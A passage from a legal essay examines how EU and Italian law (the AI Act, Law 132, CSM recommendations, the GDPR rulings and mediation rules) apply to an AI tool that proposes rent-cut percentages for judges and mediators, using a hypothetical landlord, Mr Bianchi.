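The last two duties matter most to Mr Bianchi. To obtain an explanation, he must believe that the decision harmed his health, safety or fundamental rights, and the loss of 40% of his only income gives him an argument based on the right to property. But the explanation covers only "the main elements of the decision", which need not include each feature's contribution. The duty of notice protects only individuals, so a wholesaler that is a company would have to rely on procedural law to learn about the tool.

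The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. An Italian party who hasn't been formally served with a judgment has six months from its publication to appeal, and the tool will have produced its figure before publication. A court that kept the logs for only the minimum period could therefore delete them before Mr Bianchi filed his appeal. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, which in a court should mean keeping the logs until the case is finally over.

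The duties don't apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment that came into force in July 2026 moved the date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A tool that a court bought in November 2027 could therefore operate for more than two and a half years without meeting these requirements, and one sold to private mediators could do so for longer.

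The same amendment makes bias easier to test. Developers of high-risk systems could already process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Orrick reports that the amendment extends this legal basis to other AI systems and models, if the processing is strictly necessary and the developer has first considered synthetic or less sensitive data. A matched-case test with invented tenants would often be enough, so a developer who wanted real tenants' ethnic origin would have to explain why.

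### Whether an Italian judge may consult the figure

Article 15 of Italy's artificial intelligence law, Law 132 of 2025, reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and adopting measures. It also lets the Ministry of Justice authorise AI systems for the ordinary courts until the European rules apply in full. Iannone (2025), in *Prime riflessioni sull'IA*, questions whether this power is compatible with judicial independence. The ministry must consult two agencies that answer to the government, but the law gives no real role to the Consiglio superiore della magistratura (CSM), the judicial council that protects judges' independence.

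The CSM issued its own recommendations in October 2025 and updated them on 22 July 2026, a date confirmed in L'Indipendente's *La magistratura normalizza l'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). The update concerns Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general-purpose assistant that the ministry has been trying out in the courts since January 2026. Judges may now use it to classify and summarise case documents, and to compare the parties' positions to identify what is in dispute. They may not use AI to formulate the operative part of a judgment, which contains the order, or delegate the drafting of the decision to it.

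Copilot's mistakes explain some of this caution. The CSM's *Aggiornamento delle raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2026) describes a test in which Copilot catalogued lists of property. Despite instructions to use only the documents supplied, it included a municipality that doesn't exist, without flagging any uncertainty. In a rent case, it could similarly invent a state grant that the wholesaler never received.

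Neither the law nor the CSM mentions non-binding figures, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a judge may consult one. On the permissive view, Law 132 reserves decisions to the judge, and a proposal isn't a decision. Judges already look up amounts in the Milan tables, and the CSM describes its list of permitted uses as non-exhaustive. On the strict view, the operative part of a rent judgment is largely a percentage and the months it covers, so a tool that proposes the percentage has formulated the essential part of the order.

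The permissive view fits the statute better, but the strict view is closer to the CSM's text. The CSM excludes drafting, as well as any use that amounts to preparing a judicial decision or forming the judge's conviction. A figure the judge is free to reject may not amount to either. But the CSM allows judges to use Copilot on case documents only to analyse and reconstruct the case, without affecting their legal assessment or decision, and a proposed percentage is meant to affect the decision. The CSM would allow uses of AI closer to the decision only through systems certified under the AI Act. So a judge who consulted an A.I.A.Co. figure today would probably comply with article 15's rule on decisions but would risk breaching the CSM's recommendations. The judge would also need a tool the ministry had authorised.

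Certification would be a limited safeguard, because the AI Act lets developers of systems under point 8 check their own compliance without an outside body. A certified tool for rent cuts might therefore never have been independently tested on a real lease. The CSM has reserved the right to set up a technical group to evaluate systems independently, and that group could require tests on real rulings, which A.I.A.Co. never underwent.

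The recommendations are soft law, and a breach isn't automatically a disciplinary offence. Sanlorenzo (2026), in *La responsabilità disciplinare del magistrato in caso di indebito ricorso all'intelligenza artificiale*, explains that Italian judges can be disciplined only for offences defined by statute. Several could cover improper use of AI: improperly entrusting one's own work to "others" (a word she thinks broad enough to include a machine), giving reasons in appearance only, breaking the law through inexcusable negligence, and seriously or repeatedly ignoring directives on court services. When she wrote in May 2026, no disciplinary ruling had dealt with AI.

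An appeal judgment in a tax evasion case cited rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court for civil and criminal cases, that the Court itself called "non-existent". It upheld the conviction but changed the confiscation order. After a member of parliament asked whether careless use of AI was to blame, the ministry requested an account from the president of the appeal court. Negri reports in *Judge at risk of disciplinary sanction if he uses Ai irresponsibly* that the Prosecutor General at the Court of Cassation then opened disciplinary proceedings, but that no hearing had yet been requested. AI use was suspected but had not been established.

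Anyone can detect an invented precedent by looking it up, but if a judge adopted 40% from a tool without thinking about it, the judgment would look much like one in which the judge had chosen 40% independently. Even a successful disciplinary case would not help Mr Bianchi, since, as Sanlorenzo points out, the penalty affects only the judge's employment.

He could claim compensation from the state but not from the judge, and normally only after using up his appeals. Italian law allows such claims for deliberate wrongdoing or gross negligence but largely excludes ordinary assessments of facts and law, so a cut that was ten points too high would be very unlikely to qualify.

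### When data-protection law treats a score as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Parton and colleagues argued in 2022 that this restriction doesn't apply to their tool because a judge makes the final decision. A 2023 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument.

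The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank had refused someone a loan because of a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to enter, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because only SCHUFA could explain the score and it would have had no duty to do so.

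The Court set no numerical threshold. In the German case, according to the national court, the bank refused the loan almost every time the score was low. A judge who examines the accounts, hears both sides and moves from an adjustment of 20% to one of 28% after seeing a proposal of 40% is in a very different position from that bank. A court that adopted nearly every proposal unchanged would be much closer to it, even if its judgments said that a human was in control.

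The second ruling, C-203/22 of February 2025, concerned an Austrian who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that he was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the company had used his data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company might meet the requirement by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. The judges in the Italian survey gave high ratings to this kind of explanation, known as a counterfactual. If the company claims that an answer would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

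Both rulings protect individuals, so Mr Bianchi could rely on them but a wholesaler that is a company could not. Even he would get limited help in court, because Italy's privacy code leaves these rights to procedural law when judges process data in a case. The GDPR also bars data-protection authorities from supervising courts acting in their judicial capacity, so he would have to raise the matter with the judge or on appeal.

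The SCHUFA ruling is less likely to apply to a mediator than to a judge, because in mediation the parties themselves decide whether to agree. It could matter more in negotiations with large landlords. For example, a company with 200 leases might buy forecasts from an outside supplier and refuse to give any tenant more than the forecast amount. A tenant who is a sole trader could then argue that the company draws strongly on the supplier's figure. If a court agreed, the supplier would owe the tenant an explanation, and the tenant could ask for a person to review the figure.

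### Knowable algorithms and anonymous judges

Italian administrative courts had already dealt with a similar problem. Under a 2015 recruitment plan, the education ministry used an algorithm to assign teachers to posts, and some had to move far from home for reasons nobody could explain to them. In decision 8472 of 2019, the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that public bodies may use algorithms but set conditions. People affected must be able to find out who created the algorithm, how it was developed, how it decides, and which data it uses. An official must be able to check the result and take responsibility for it. The Council also rejected commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold this information, and treated the ministry's procedure as defective because it was impossible to understand how posts had been assigned.

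The decision governs administrative bodies, not judgments, but Parton and colleagues adopt its list of conditions almost word for word. They propose to meet them by making every component open source, which would satisfy some of them. Mr Bianchi could find out who had built the model and which judges had answered the questionnaire, at least those who agreed to be named. But a random forest's code doesn't show why the model produced a particular figure, and the Council required the decision mechanism to be knowable. A linear formula or a points table would meet that condition much more easily.

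France restricts transparency about individual judges and court clerks. Since a reform of March 2019, nobody may reuse their identity data to evaluate, analyse, compare or predict their professional practices. Offenders risk up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. A French developer therefore can't sell a lawyer a forecast of what a particular judge will award, or use a judge's name as a feature in a model, even if that might make its predictions more accurate.

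The ban protects judges from pressure and makes it harder for wealthy litigants to seek out a favourable judge. It also makes unequal treatment harder to detect. Anyone who repeated Cahuc and colleagues' comparison of French judges using names from published rulings would first have to consider the criminal law. Researchers can probably avoid the problem by asking consenting judges to decide invented cases and identifying them only by number.

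Italy has no equivalent criminal ban, but the CSM says AI searches of court archives must not become a way to profile individual judges. A court that wanted to know whether its judges treated unrepresented tenants differently would therefore do best to publish only combined results.

### Whether reasons and an ordinary appeal are enough

Parton and colleagues see no need for a special remedy, because the judge must still give reasons for the award and the parties can appeal as usual. These safeguards work reasonably well when the judgment mentions the tool. Mr Bianchi can object that the model used the wrong loss of income or that other judges' habits don't justify 40%, and the appeal court can reassess the facts and the amount. A further appeal to the Court of Cassation would help him less, because that court reviews errors of law and whether the reasons meet a minimum standard, not whether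 40% was too much.

Suppose instead that the judge doesn't mention the tool. Its proposal of 40% was based on an 80% loss of income, but Mr Bianchi proves at the hearing that the loss was 60%. The judge would have ordered 30% without the proposal. After seeing it, the judge orders 36% and explains that the wholesaler lost 60% of its income and that fairness requires the parties to share the burden. The extra six percentage points cost Mr Bianchi €7,392.

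He can still argue on appeal that 36% is too high, but the reasons contain no false statement, and 36% is within the range that judges might choose. If the proposal were in the file, he could show that it rested on a loss the judge had rejected. An ordinary appeal is therefore sufficient only if he knows what he can challenge.

Recent Italian cases suggest that parties often learn about AI use in court decisions by accident. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* reports on a tax decision that contained a chatbot's message that it had removed duplications. In Oristano, a civil judgment included a chatbot's offer to prepare a paragraph. According to L'Italiano's *«Perfetto, ti scrivo la sentenza»* (2026), the appeal court declined to annul it because the phrase didn't prove that the judge had delegated the decision. If a leftover message is not enough evidence,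 a party who only suspects AI use has almost no chance of getting a judgment annulled on that ground.

The Court of Cassation has not yet settled whether judges may use AI to draft judgments. Litigants in a dispute with the Metropolitan City of Catania asked it to refer the question to its United Sections, the panel that resolves major legal questions. In order no. 27957 of 28 October 2026, the Court postponed the case so that two related appeals could be heard together. Studio Cataldi's *Giustizia e algoritmi* stresses that the Court neither found that the lower judges had used AI nor said whether they could have.

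Italy's Law 132 requires lawyers to tell their clients in clear language which AI systems they use. But no equivalent provision expressly requires judges to tell the parties, and the AI Act's duty of notice won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

A simple rule would close much of the gap. Whenever a judge consults a tool, the case file should contain the tool's proposal, the facts entered, the version of the model and its usual error. This would take little extra work, since the system has to log its use anyway. Unlike a textbook, which both sides can read, a tool calculates a figure from the parties' own accounts. Disclosure is therefore reasonable even though judges might object that they don't have to list every textbook or conversation that influenced them. A more serious objection is that the proposal might anchor the appeal judges too. They could reduce that risk by settling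 on their own figure before opening that part of the file.

Colombia has gone further towards such a rule. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT whether an autistic child was exempt from certain medical fees, and included the questions and answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in judgment T-323 of 2024. It found no breach of due process, because the judge had consulted the chatbot only after reaching a reasoned decision. It also set out principles for future cases, including that judges should state clearly whether they used AI, to what extent, and where the results appear in the decision. The country's judicial council issued guidelines in December 2024.

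Under the Colombian approach, Mr Bianchi would learn that a tool had proposed 40%. The judgment would also raise doubts about how the judge had used the tool, because a figure seen before the decision can influence it, unlike an answer obtained afterwards. Colombia's rule, like any duty to disclose, depends on judges' honesty, but a judge there who doesn't disclose using a tool at least departs from a stated standard.

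### When there is no judgment to appeal

If Mr Bianchi accepts the 40% in mediation, he loses the chance of a better figure and has few grounds for challenging the settlement later. Parton and colleagues rely on the parties' freedom to refuse and go to court, but that freedom protects a landlord only if he doubts the forecast. Under the Italian Civil Code, a party can't set aside a settlement because its terms were unfavourable or because they misunderstood the law on the point in dispute. A party can seek annulment for fraud or duress, but an honest forecast that was ten points too high involves neither.

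He would have little claim against the developer either, unless it had broken a contract with him or been at fault under national law. The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates harm such as injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss like an excessive rent cut.

Refusing the tool's figure can also be expensive, even though it formally binds nobody. In Italy, parties must try mediation before suing over a lease, and if they don't agree, the mediator may make a formal proposal. A party that refuses the proposal, sues and wins a judgment matching it exactly can't recover the legal costs it incurred after the proposal and must pay the other side's for the same period. Suppose the mediator proposes the 40% rent reduction the tool suggests, the wholesaler refuses, and a judge who consults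 the same tool orders 40%. The wholesaler gets its reduction but pays both sides' costs from the date of the proposal. A mediator and a judge would rarely choose the same percentage independently, but a shared tool makes an exact match much more likely.

Mediators could avoid this by keeping forecasts out of formal proposals. If an agreement relies on a forecast, they could also attach the forecast and the facts used to produce it. The parties could then add a clause that reopens the amount if one of those facts proves false. If Mr Bianchi discovered that the wholesaler had received state support, he would have a right under the contract to a new calculation, without having to prove fraud.
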